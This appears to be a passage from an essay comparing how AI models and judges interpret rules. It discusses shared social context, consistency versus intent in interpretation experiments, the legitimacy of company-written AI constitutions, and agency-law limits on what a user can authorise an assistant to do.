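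Judges also live among the people they judge, and their rulings may affect them too. Much of law depends on this shared life. Kolt and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would upset practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept. Caputo suggests that models take part in this shared life to some extent, because they learned language from the way people use it, but he warns that training data favour majority views. The data also age, so after decades of use a model's knowledge might fit an earlier generation of users better than its present ones. New human decisions about new cases would help to keep that knowledge current, but the results still would not affect the model as they can affect a judge.

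The experiments on interpretation reward agreement, but interpreters can agree on a wrong answer. If all 12 interpreters decided that the soup recipe broke the duty to prioritise reducing global risks, disagreement would be zero, yet nobody who wrote such a rule could have wanted that result. He and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee that an interpretation matches the rulemaker's intent. Courts publish dissents, like Livingston's in the fox case, and a later court can adopt them. The best argument for consistency is that people can predict a consistent model, and a developer can find and correct a steady error more easily than one that comes and goes. That argument holds only if someone keeps comparing the model's answers with what the rulemaker wanted.

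Better engineering will not give an AI system a public mandate. A Swiss judge may make a rule to fill a gap because the legislature delegated that power, but private companies write most of the rules for AI models. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI systems could, without legitimate authority, come to shape the laws that govern them. Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI model, and they submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Caputo objects that the majority's principles would govern the model even for people who voted against them. A vote on general principles also does not settle the cases that those principles leave open.

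Under agency law, people can authorise an agent to make choices that are theirs to make, so an AI assistant needs no public mandate to choose between two flights for its user. But a user cannot authorise the assistant to give up somebody else's privacy.
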